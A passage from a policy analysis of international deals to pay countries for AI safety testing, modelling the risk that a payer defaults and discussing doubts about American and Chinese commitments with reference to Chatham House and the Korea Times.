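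A payer can also break its promise. Once A has run the tests, B is safer and can save 55 by refusing to pay. It has a reason to pay only if it wants more tests in future. At a price of 55, B gains 15 from each round, so paying is worthwhile only if it expects at least four more rounds. At 65 it would have to expect at least 14, and at 70 it would gain nothing from continuing. Raising the payment to keep A honest therefore gives B more reason to default.

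Shorter stages reduce B's temptation to default. If B pays after each fifth of the tests, defaulting saves it only 11, while each later fifth is worth 3 to it. B will therefore pay if it expects four more stages, which is less than one full round.

A recipient that expects its payer to default will ask for more. Let d be the chance that the payer won't pay even when the recipient has complied. Honesty then requires

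p(1 − d)T ≥ 30

At 50 percent detection, a fully reliable payer has to offer 60, and one that defaults a fifth of the time has to offer 75.

Other countries have reason to doubt American promises in particular. Chatham House's paper on the deadlock notes that the United States has withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization. Washington has also been inconsistent about access to AI models, which would be one of its most valuable payments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises restrictions on foreign access that extended to allies and their safety institutes. The problem is not only American, since donors recently cut their contributions to the Montreal Protocol's fund.

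A payer that judges compliance itself can falsely accuse an honest country of cheating and keep the money. China may expect this. The Korea Times reports that a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. An independent body that ruled on breaches would protect the recipient from false accusations. If a third party already held the money, the payer couldn't keep it by ignoring the ruling.

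The Korea Times article opposes any package deal with China and argues that safety talks should be kept apart from the economic contest, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Conditional payments make testing part of a bargain, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the testing. The two governments could at least keep incident warnings outside the bargain.
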